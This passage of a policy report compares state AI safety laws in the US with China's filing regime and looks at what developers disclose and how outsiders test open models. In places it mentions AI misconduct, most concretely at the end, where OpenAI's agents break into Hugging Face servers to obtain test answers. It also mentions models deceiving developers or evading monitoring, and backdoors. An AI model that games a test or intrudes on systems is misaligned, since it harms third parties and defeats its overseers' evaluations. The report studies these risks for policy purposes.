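Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the Legislature amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they bring the act closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's SB 315 copies most of SB 53's definitions, including all four kinds of incident, but also requires an audit.

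| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Once the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, California's 15-day reporting deadline will matter less in practice, because a developer that operates in both states will already have had to report the same incident to New York.

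New York chose an unusual regulator, the Department of Financial Services. It supervises banks and insurers, including branches of foreign banks, so it probably has more experience with foreign regulators than an emergency-management office does. Its new AI office can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so some details of how it handles filings may be set by regulation, without a vote in the Legislature. Davis Polk notes that, as in California, the office may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own.

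Illinois's confidentiality rules closely follow California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The agency and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the federal government and other state bodies after considering the same risks as in California. Neither state's list of recipients includes foreign governments. Illinois's first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2029, two years after California's.

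The Illinois audit is likely to be more useful abroad than anything else in the three laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's safety section, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The EU's Code of Practice relies instead on the company's own yearly check.

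Illinois receives the same redacted copy of the audit report as the public, and officials who request access also get a redacted version. A ministry in Nairobi can therefore read as much of the audit as the Illinois agency normally does, which is rare for a document about a developer's failures.

It is unclear how far the audits can be trusted, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither must have a financial interest in the other and the payment must not depend on the findings. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. However, the auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law.

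### California's recommendations of November 2026

In September 2026, after the hackings by AI agents, Newsom ordered Cal OES and another agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. He released their 85-page plan on November 18. It proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). It would also extend disclosure to cases in which developers lose control of a model. The Los Angeles Times gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

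With those changes, Cal OES would learn of such an attack within two days, whether or not anyone was hurt. Foreign governments would benefit mainly through the annual report, whose totals would include the kind of event they worry about most. Counting more incidents would also make it harder to identify the company behind each one.

The plan would also add to the confidential files by requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, a figure rival governments would value highly. Licensed verifiers would test models and give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. California's regulators would then know much more than foreign readers, unlike regulators in Illinois.

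None of this is binding. The Legislature returns on December 7, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. Anthropic welcomed the plan for moving the discussion forward but did not endorse the new deadline.

More reports and a shorter deadline would make it harder for Cal OES to decide which ones need attention first. In their study for the Carnegie Endowment, published eight days before the plan, Ziosi and co-authors list the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also advise the state to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Cal OES may consider their advice, since one co-author now works there. Another is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, so the study is not wholly independent of the industry.

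SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every report from a developer but sets no order of priority. If Cal OES asked on its form where the harm occurred, it could quickly pick out the incidents another country needs to know about. It would still have to send those reports to Washington and let federal officials decide whether to tell that country, because none of the changes in the governor's announcement would let it contact a foreign government itself.

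## What Chinese AI filings contain and what is published from them

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has accepted filings for more than 1,200 AI services, so it probably receives more paperwork on AI than the AI Office and Cal OES combined. Most of it concerns the text and images that a service might show the Chinese public. Foreign officials who worry about weapons or escaped models would find less in these files than they might expect from the number of filings. CAC publishes almost nothing from them.

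### Which services need a filing

The duty to file comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory could therefore sell access to a powerful model abroad without filing anything under the Measures.

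A service must also be able to influence or mobilise the public, which is a vague test. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* lists translation tools, coding assistants and AI functions in cars among the products that may need a filing. Sabio wrote it for AppInChina, which sells help with filings and benefits if more businesses think they must file. But Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for Chinese businesses, also warns companies not to assume that they are exempt because someone else built their model.

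A company needs a full filing if it offers the public a model it trained itself or an unfiled open model it runs on its own servers. If its application only calls a model that another company has filed, it can use a lighter procedure called registration. A company that fine-tunes a filed model may need a full filing, but Mondaq notes that no public rule specifies how much fine-tuning triggers one.

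### How a company files

1. The company tests its service against a national standard and writes a safety assessment. Under TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier version of the standard, it could do this itself or hire an outside assessor. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign a self-assessment.
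2. It submits the assessment to the CAC office in its province, with a description of the model, the training data and the service's controls.
3. Officials may test the service through accounts that the company gives them. According to Sabio, filings often stall because the product lacks a control that the paperwork describes.
4. The provincial office passes the file up to the central CAC, as the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* explains.
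5. CAC adds the service to its public list with a filing number, which the company must display in its product.

Sabio says a full filing can take several months and that there is no guaranteed processing time.

Registration ends at the local office. It mainly establishes who runs the application, which filed model it calls and how the company will meet its own safety duties, so a registration file contains little about the model itself.

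Many companies must also file their algorithms under older rules. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination "dual filing". The algorithm file includes a second self-assessment and a text the company proposes for publication.

The live tests give CAC an advantage over Cal OES, which receives documents from developers but has no duty under SB 53 to test their models. CAC therefore doesn't have to rely only on what a company says in its filing. However, the officials test for compliance with Chinese rules, which may have little to do with what a foreign ministry wants to know.

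### What the safety assessment measures

The standard now in force is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it builds on the 2024 document from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but its stated purposes include supporting the filing procedure, and Sabio treats it as the baseline for a full filing. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

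| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

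Under the standard's reference method, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The per-risk minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the rest. It then asks the model at least 1,000 of the questions, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

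Two further sets, each of at least 500 questions, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set, which covers the political and discriminatory risks. The second set contains acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse at most 5% of a sample from it, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

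The training data must also pass a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96% of which must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" information. The company may not use any source in which such information exceeds 5%.

Rival governments would probably be more interested in the technical description. According to Sabio, a full filing includes the model's architecture, training methods and computing resources, and the scale of its training data. The 2024 document also required companies to assess how secure and stable their chip supply was, which would have interested the American officials who control chip exports. The 2025 standard dropped that requirement.

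### How little of the file concerns severe risks

The 31 risks do not include help with biological or chemical weapons, or a model escaping its developer's control. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated a 2024 draft of *Cybersecurity Technology* and judged that its main purpose was to suppress content the Communist Party objects to. The centre's examples include bullying and hate speech, which many other governments also restrict.

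This emphasis predates the rules on generative AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, already required a filing and a safety assessment if an algorithm could influence or mobilise the public. The Interim Measures apply the same test to generative AI. The test is a sensible way to select services for censorship, but it identifies dangerous models only by accident, because a model that is good at designing pathogens may have no influence on public opinion.

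The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in chapter 4, and the required assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could complete it without testing for any of these severe risks. The 2025 standard has no such passage.

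A careful developer might still include questions about weapons, perhaps under terrorism or harm to health. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 questions ask how to make a nerve agent. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. If the model answered all ten in full and gave acceptable answers to the other 990, it would score 99% and pass easily. A foreign government that obtained this score could not tell from it that the model had answered the nerve agent questions. It would need the results for each kind of question, which the standard does not require companies to report.

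Loss of control is even harder to detect this way, because a model that can evade monitoring may still give acceptable answers to every question. The standard does, however, require companies to check for backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) and to keep the systems used to train a model separate from those used to run it. Both measures could help with containment, though the standard presents the separation as protection against data leaks and improper access.

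Enforcement also concentrates on content and missing paperwork. Yin and colleagues cite the founder of the companion app Alien Chat, who faces criminal prosecution over pornographic material its AI generated. In April 2026, CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI applications, including failures to file or register. According to Mondaq, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products that broke the rules.

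### What the public registry shows

On September 23, 2026, CAC announced the filing of miclaw, an AI service that runs on phones made by Xiaomi, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reported. DataGuidance's *China* lists the main fields in the public registry, and Sabio describes what a full filing covers. Together they show how much of a file on a service like miclaw stays confidential:

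| Subject | What the registry shows | What the file covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name, miclaw | Architecture, version, functions and training methods |
| Company | Xiaomi's name as provider | Responsible staff, hosting providers and licences |
| Location | The province of filing | How the company deploys the service |
| Training data | Nothing | Sources, types, languages and scale |
| Safety | A filing number | The safety assessment and test results |

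Readers cannot tell from the number how well miclaw scored or whether it met every requirement. Under the 2024 document, a company could submit an assessment concluding that it only partly met the requirements, if it explained why.

A filed name may also cover several generations of a model. Sabio gives the filed name of DeepSeek's service as "DeepSeek", without a version number, so a foreign official can't tell from it which model the company tested. Companies must update a filing when its details change, but the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports only one changed filing in two months, among more than a thousand services. Chinese companies update their models far more often than that, so most updates probably don't appear in the registry.

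The registry has grown quickly. The figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2024, MLex for 2025, Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) for June 2026, and CAC's notice for October.

| Date | Services with a full filing | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
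| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

China added more filed services in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and the number of registered applications more than doubled. These figures count services and applications, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They are a much better measure of how widely Chinese businesses are deploying AI than of how capable it is.

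Foreign trackers such as Digital Policy Alert and MLex have mainly taken counts and dates from the registry. The registry also shows where the industry is located. Beijing accounts for 30% of filed models, according to the city government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Provincial offices also publish lists, sometimes much sooner than CAC. Shanghai announced 16 newly filed services on July 27, 2026, seven weeks before Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported the national figures for July and August.

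The filing number is most useful for tracing an application to its model. Applications must display the name and number of the filed model they use. If Indonesian officials were worried about a Chinese homework app, they could use the number shown in its Chinese version to find out whose model it ran on. If another app using the same model then malfunctioned, they would know to check the homework app too. But the version sold in Indonesia might use a different model, because the Chinese display rule protects users in China.

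### Incident reports

Chinese companies must report some incidents much faster than European or American law requires. Under rules CAC issued in September 2025, most network operators must report relatively serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial CAC office within four hours, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Central government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure follow separate rules.

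TC260 published a guide for generative AI services in the same month. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and tells companies to report immediately if an incident at one of the top three levels meets any of these conditions:

- it happens five times within 24 hours;
- it affects more than 10,000 users;
- it may have a harmful effect on society.

The guide's examples of serious incidents include large data leaks and grave violations of socialist core values. A chatbot that insulted the Communist Party in front of 20,000 users would count as a serious incident.

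The rules fit AI accidents less well. If a Chinese model broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, the victim would probably have to report the intrusion within four hours. The developer might also have to report it after learning of the attack. But neither set of rules fits a model that deceived its developer in a laboratory without affecting a network or users. California could require a report in that case if the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

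The reports go to Chinese authorities, so a foreign government could benefit from the four-hour deadline only if those authorities chose to pass on a warning. The authorities would have the information early enough for a warning to help.

### Newer rules on advanced AI

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article that supports AI development and calls for attention to ethics and for monitoring and assessing risks. Mondaq's account mentions no danger thresholds or new filings.

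A draft from August 2025 comes closer to regulating loss of control. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other bodies proposed requiring outside experts to approve some AI research after an initial ethics review. This would include research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, systems that guide public opinion, and systems that merge humans with machines. Because the requirement would apply to research, reviewers could examine models that the public never uses and that CAC's filing system would miss. Foreign governments would benefit only if the reviewers published their findings or China shared them.

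Yin and colleagues report that AI companions, services that imitate human personalities, must undergo a CAC security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users. CAC counted one such service among its new filings for September and October.

### Chinese limits on foreign access

Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires officials and assessors to keep confidential any state secrets, trade secrets and personal information they learn in their work. The Measures have no equivalent of the AI Act's paragraph on sharing files with foreign regulators. China could agree to share files with another government, but it would need another legal basis.

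Asking the company instead is also difficult. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal information. The Chinese term for law enforcement can include administrative regulators, so it probably covers the AI Office. If the Office asked DeepSeek for its CAC filing, DeepSeek would risk a penalty in China if it complied and in Europe if it refused. It might avoid both penalties by having staff in Europe write a new document from information already held there, but that document would lack anything available only in China.

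Chinese authorities can also classify scientific and technological information as a state secret, in which case a company that passed it to a foreign ministry could face criminal charges.

Export controls may add another obstacle. On October 16, 2026, China proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* explains that the restrictions depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. On that reading, refusal scores should be safe to send abroad, but the parts of a filing that reveal most about a model's capabilities, such as a detailed account of its training, might need a licence.

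The proposal leaves foreign governments free to examine Chinese AI products. It exempts services that companies offer abroad through a website or programming interface, even if the underlying model contains restricted technology. It also exempts technology that is already public. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the registration they needed to release models openly and license them overseas.

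A foreign laboratory can repeat much of the Chinese assessment on a released model, because the standard is public and describes how to build the test questions. The laboratory could write its own set, run it on the model and compare the result with the 90% pass mark. It could also add a thousand questions about weapons and report those results separately. If the developer had published the model's weights, the laboratory could test the model without the filters the company adds to its own service. It would then know more about the weapons risk than a CAC official whose file contained only the overall score.

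Apple Intelligence was among the phone services whose filings CAC announced in July 2026, according to Sabio. American officials could also learn from Apple what CAC asked for and how it tested the service, as long as Apple did not hand over data stored in China or disclose anything that Chinese law treats as secret.

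## What American and Chinese developers publish about safety

Chinese regulators publish almost nothing from their AI filings, so foreign officials depend mainly on what Chinese developers choose to release. These developers write far less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American companies do, but they often release the weights of their best models, which most American companies keep private.

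### How outsiders score the public record

The most detailed comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, one of them from Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3, an A+. The table shows four of the six areas.

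| Developer | Home country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | D |
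| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, but a company's nationality doesn't reliably predict its score. xAI scores below two Chinese developers, and Mistral, which is based in the EU, scores lowest. The gap between American and Chinese companies is narrower for current harms, which the experts judged mainly by how models perform on safety benchmarks and what has gone wrong in use. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than both Meta and xAI in that category.

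An F for risk assessment therefore doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Z.ai was the only Chinese developer to answer the survey, so the institute had less information about the others. Some indicators also fit Chinese companies badly. One is whether a company has reported to a G7 scheme, although China isn't a member of the G7. Under another, companies get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, a policy position that has little to do with openness.

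DeepSeek does much better in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford University project that scored 13 companies out of 100. According to Aigazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*, DeepSeek got 32, compared with 31 for Meta, 35 for OpenAI and 46 for Anthropic. The index covers many topics besides risk, including training data and economic impact, so a company can score respectably without publishing any weapons tests. The index is also out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models scored, and DeepSeek's was R1, from January 2025. Stanford's researchers had to compile the reports on DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic themselves, while OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own.

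*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, compares companies' safety frameworks without scoring them. It is published by METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models. The frameworks share elements such as plans for oversight and for revising the policy, but they differ in other ways. xAI, for example, relies on numerical benchmarks more heavily than most. A ministry can use the comparison to learn what a company has promised, but not whether the company keeps its promises. The comparison can't be used this way for Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, none of which has published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute.

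Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs its own tests on American and Chinese models and combines the results into a risk index. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes an earlier round of tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. Scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early, and their cyber risk then declined. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of its testing platform the month before, so the new figures may not be comparable with the old ones.

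### An American system card beside a Chinese model card

Judging by the Future of Life Institute's summary for its experts, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 covers far more than the *GLM-5.3* card that Z.ai published with that model's weights.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical tests | Trials by nine biology and two chemistry experts; virology tasks; attempts to evade DNA-synthesis screening | None |
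| Cyber tests | 96% on 35 hacking challenges; attacks on the Firefox browser; a simulated attack on a company network, run by the British AI Security Institute | 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding software flaws; 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them |
| Danger thresholds | Below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research; uncertain for known weapons | None |
| Safeguards | Protections at or above Anthropic's third safety level; training meant to weaken cyber skills | None |
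| Incidents | Case studies of the model's failures, but no reported harm to outsiders | None |

Z.ai's card is still informative about hacking. The company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". In six hours, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of the 869 tasks on the ExploitGym test, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had solved 39. Both use the same base model, so all of the gain came from later training. A rival ministry would want to know this, but Z.ai presents the results as achievements and does not say what score would worry it.

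Anthropic's thresholds make its reasoning easier to follow, though outsiders can't check all of it. The company concluded that Opus 4.7 could not automate its AI research partly because a responsible officer judged that the model was far from replacing senior staff. For known biological and chemical weapons, the company said it could not be confident that the model was below the threshold, so it required the stricter protections.

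The comparison is somewhat unfair to Z.ai, whose card is a short page for people who want to run the model, but a fuller document wouldn't have helped much. Z.ai's longer technical report on GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which the Future of Life Institute did not count as risk assessment. The institute found no details of biological or chemical tests in the report, and no mention of any dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max.

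A foreign official who read only GLM-5.3's model card would have missed Z.ai's safety precautions, which the company announced elsewhere. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the release of the model's weights by two weeks for safety work. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai also added safeguards against malicious requests and reserved the most sensitive hacking features for vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

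### Chinese commitments and the Shanghai framework

Chinese developers have also made joint safety commitments, in December 2024 and again in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek did not join the second round. Some Chinese companies had also signed the international commitments made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. By October 2025 none of them had fulfilled those commitments, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. One expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel called the commitments signed by companies without frameworks "generic".

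Chinese companies may also mean something different by "safety" than foreign readers do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes a researcher who found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between American and Chinese developers. But the organisation warns that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies, and that the state's idea of safety differs sharply from that of freer societies. A Chinese company's promise to test for "safety risks" may refer only to the kind of content that CAC's filings cover.

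Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has been much more specific. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research without human control;
- strategic deception;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

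For these risks, the framework uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. Developers can deploy a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards, and if a model crosses the red line, developers should suspend its development or deployment. The laboratory tested recent models from several developers and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line.

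This is closer to an American safety framework than anything the Future of Life Institute found at the Chinese companies it graded. But the laboratory can't make promises on behalf of DeepSeek or Alibaba, so a foreign government should treat its results as those of an outside tester. Concordia's monitoring isn't a fully independent check on those results either, because Concordia and the laboratory wrote the framework together.

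Other Chinese bodies also publish on severe risks. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has no legal force, but its second version called on developers to test regularly for loss of control. A third version appeared in September 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute, had invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. A major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

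### Why Chinese developers publish less

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, while the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks. But much of the American disclosure came before the law. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The law has probably done less to get American companies to start publishing than it does to keep them from cutting back.

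It would also do little to make Z.ai publish more. The company's 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of SB 53's threshold for large developers. If revenue doubled again in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, it would still be less than half the threshold. Alibaba's revenue is far too high for it to benefit from that threshold.

The Future of Life Institute suggests that different regulatory expectations may partly explain why Chinese developers make so few voluntary commitments. These developers may report to the state what American developers publish. But regulatory filings don't explain the missing results of tests for weapons or loss of control, because CAC's safety assessment doesn't require those tests. Chinese officials may still obtain such results informally.

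Language explains little of the difference between what American and Chinese developers appear to publish about safety. Z.ai, for example, published the GLM-5.3 card and the GLM-5 technical report in English. Western scorers are more likely to overlook work by Chinese institutes than these developer documents, because foreign readers often rely on translators such as ChinAI to read the institutes' work.

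Commercial strategy is a better explanation. A company that gives away its weights needs programmers to adopt its model, and a table of coding scores helps persuade them. A study with virologists is expensive and attracts few customers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* found that openness does not guarantee transparency. The Stanford index gave almost the same score to two open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4.

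Anthropic published much more than Z.ai about a model with similar cyber capabilities, so weaker models may not fully explain why Chinese developers reported less. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which METR had reviewed. Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

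Capability may still affect when a company begins to disclose. Z.ai gave one hacking score in its report on GLM-5 and, as CAISI noted, none for GLM-5.2. When GLM-5.3 turned out to be much better at hacking, the company published results from three hacking tests and explained its precautions. If other Chinese developers do the same as their models improve, the gap could narrow. One company's behaviour over one summer is weak evidence for that. Commercial incentives and the lack of legal duties explain more of the present gap.

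### Testing a model instead of reading about it

A foreign government that has a model's weights can examine the model directly, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and doesn't have to rely on the developer's documents. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI from an American national security perspective, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose highly capable models have open weights.

Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled, so it did not need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could not see the questions.

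| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused during ten tasks that required building working attacks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models. Misuse could be easier than these results suggest, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its tendency to refuse.

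CAISI's assessment provides a check on Z.ai's claims. Z.ai said GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have seen in advance. Z.ai later reported an ExploitBench score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which is close to CAISI's result, although the two ran the test differently. A ministry relying on Z.ai's announcement would have overestimated the model's programming ability and had no cyber figures for it until August.

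Other governments could repeat much of this. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes in the compressed format CAISI used for GLM-5.2. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need six chips. A standard server has eight, and many governments could afford to rent one. Writing good tests would be harder, because CAISI keeps its biology questions and some of its other tests private. Cooperation can help with that. The American and British institutes jointly evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

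The same method doesn't work on the leading American models, whose weights are secret. CAISI tested the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. METR's *Featured Research* lists its evaluations of recent American models as partnerships, and its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen as having "No company involvement". Officials in Nairobi could therefore measure a Chinese model's capabilities more thoroughly than an American one's. They need American system cards partly because they can't run such tests on American models themselves.

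The weights of a downloaded model contain no record of incidents or of how well the developer protects its servers. They also reveal nothing directly about any stronger model the company has not released. A week after the release of GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) still described China's progress towards frontier models as one of the biggest unknowns in AI security.

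Testing also begins too late to prevent a release. Z.ai has acknowledged that it can't control how people modify GLM-5.3 once they have the weights. If CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 could design a pathogen, it could have warned other governments but not recalled the copies already downloaded. The AI Office gets a signatory's Model Report while there is still time to object.

### What public documents let readers check

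Anyone can compare a developer's published promises with its published results. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Foreign officials could read the company's framework and system card and form their own view. They could not have followed the dispute if the evidence had been in a confidential file at Cal OES.

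Officials can also quote a public document in parliament, question the company about it or send it to another government without anyone's consent, but an AI Office employee can't freely do any of this with the same information in a Model Report. Publication also lets people with skills a regulator may lack examine the work, such as virologists who can judge whether a test was realistic.

The public record has its largest gaps on the subjects a rival government would most want to know about. The Future of Life Institute couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. It found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety evaluations, and some developers pay their outside testers. Its experts also found no controlled trials measuring how much the flagship models they graded help people cause harm.

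Companies publish little about what happens before a model's release. Only OpenAI explained how testing by outsiders related to internal use of its models, and it said this testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. California's confidential summaries cover the risks of internal use, but foreign readers have to wait for the system card.

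## Who was told what after the AI incidents of 2026

Foreign governments can trace five failures of AI control in 2026 because companies, victims or outside researchers published accounts of them. All five involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step.

- In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).
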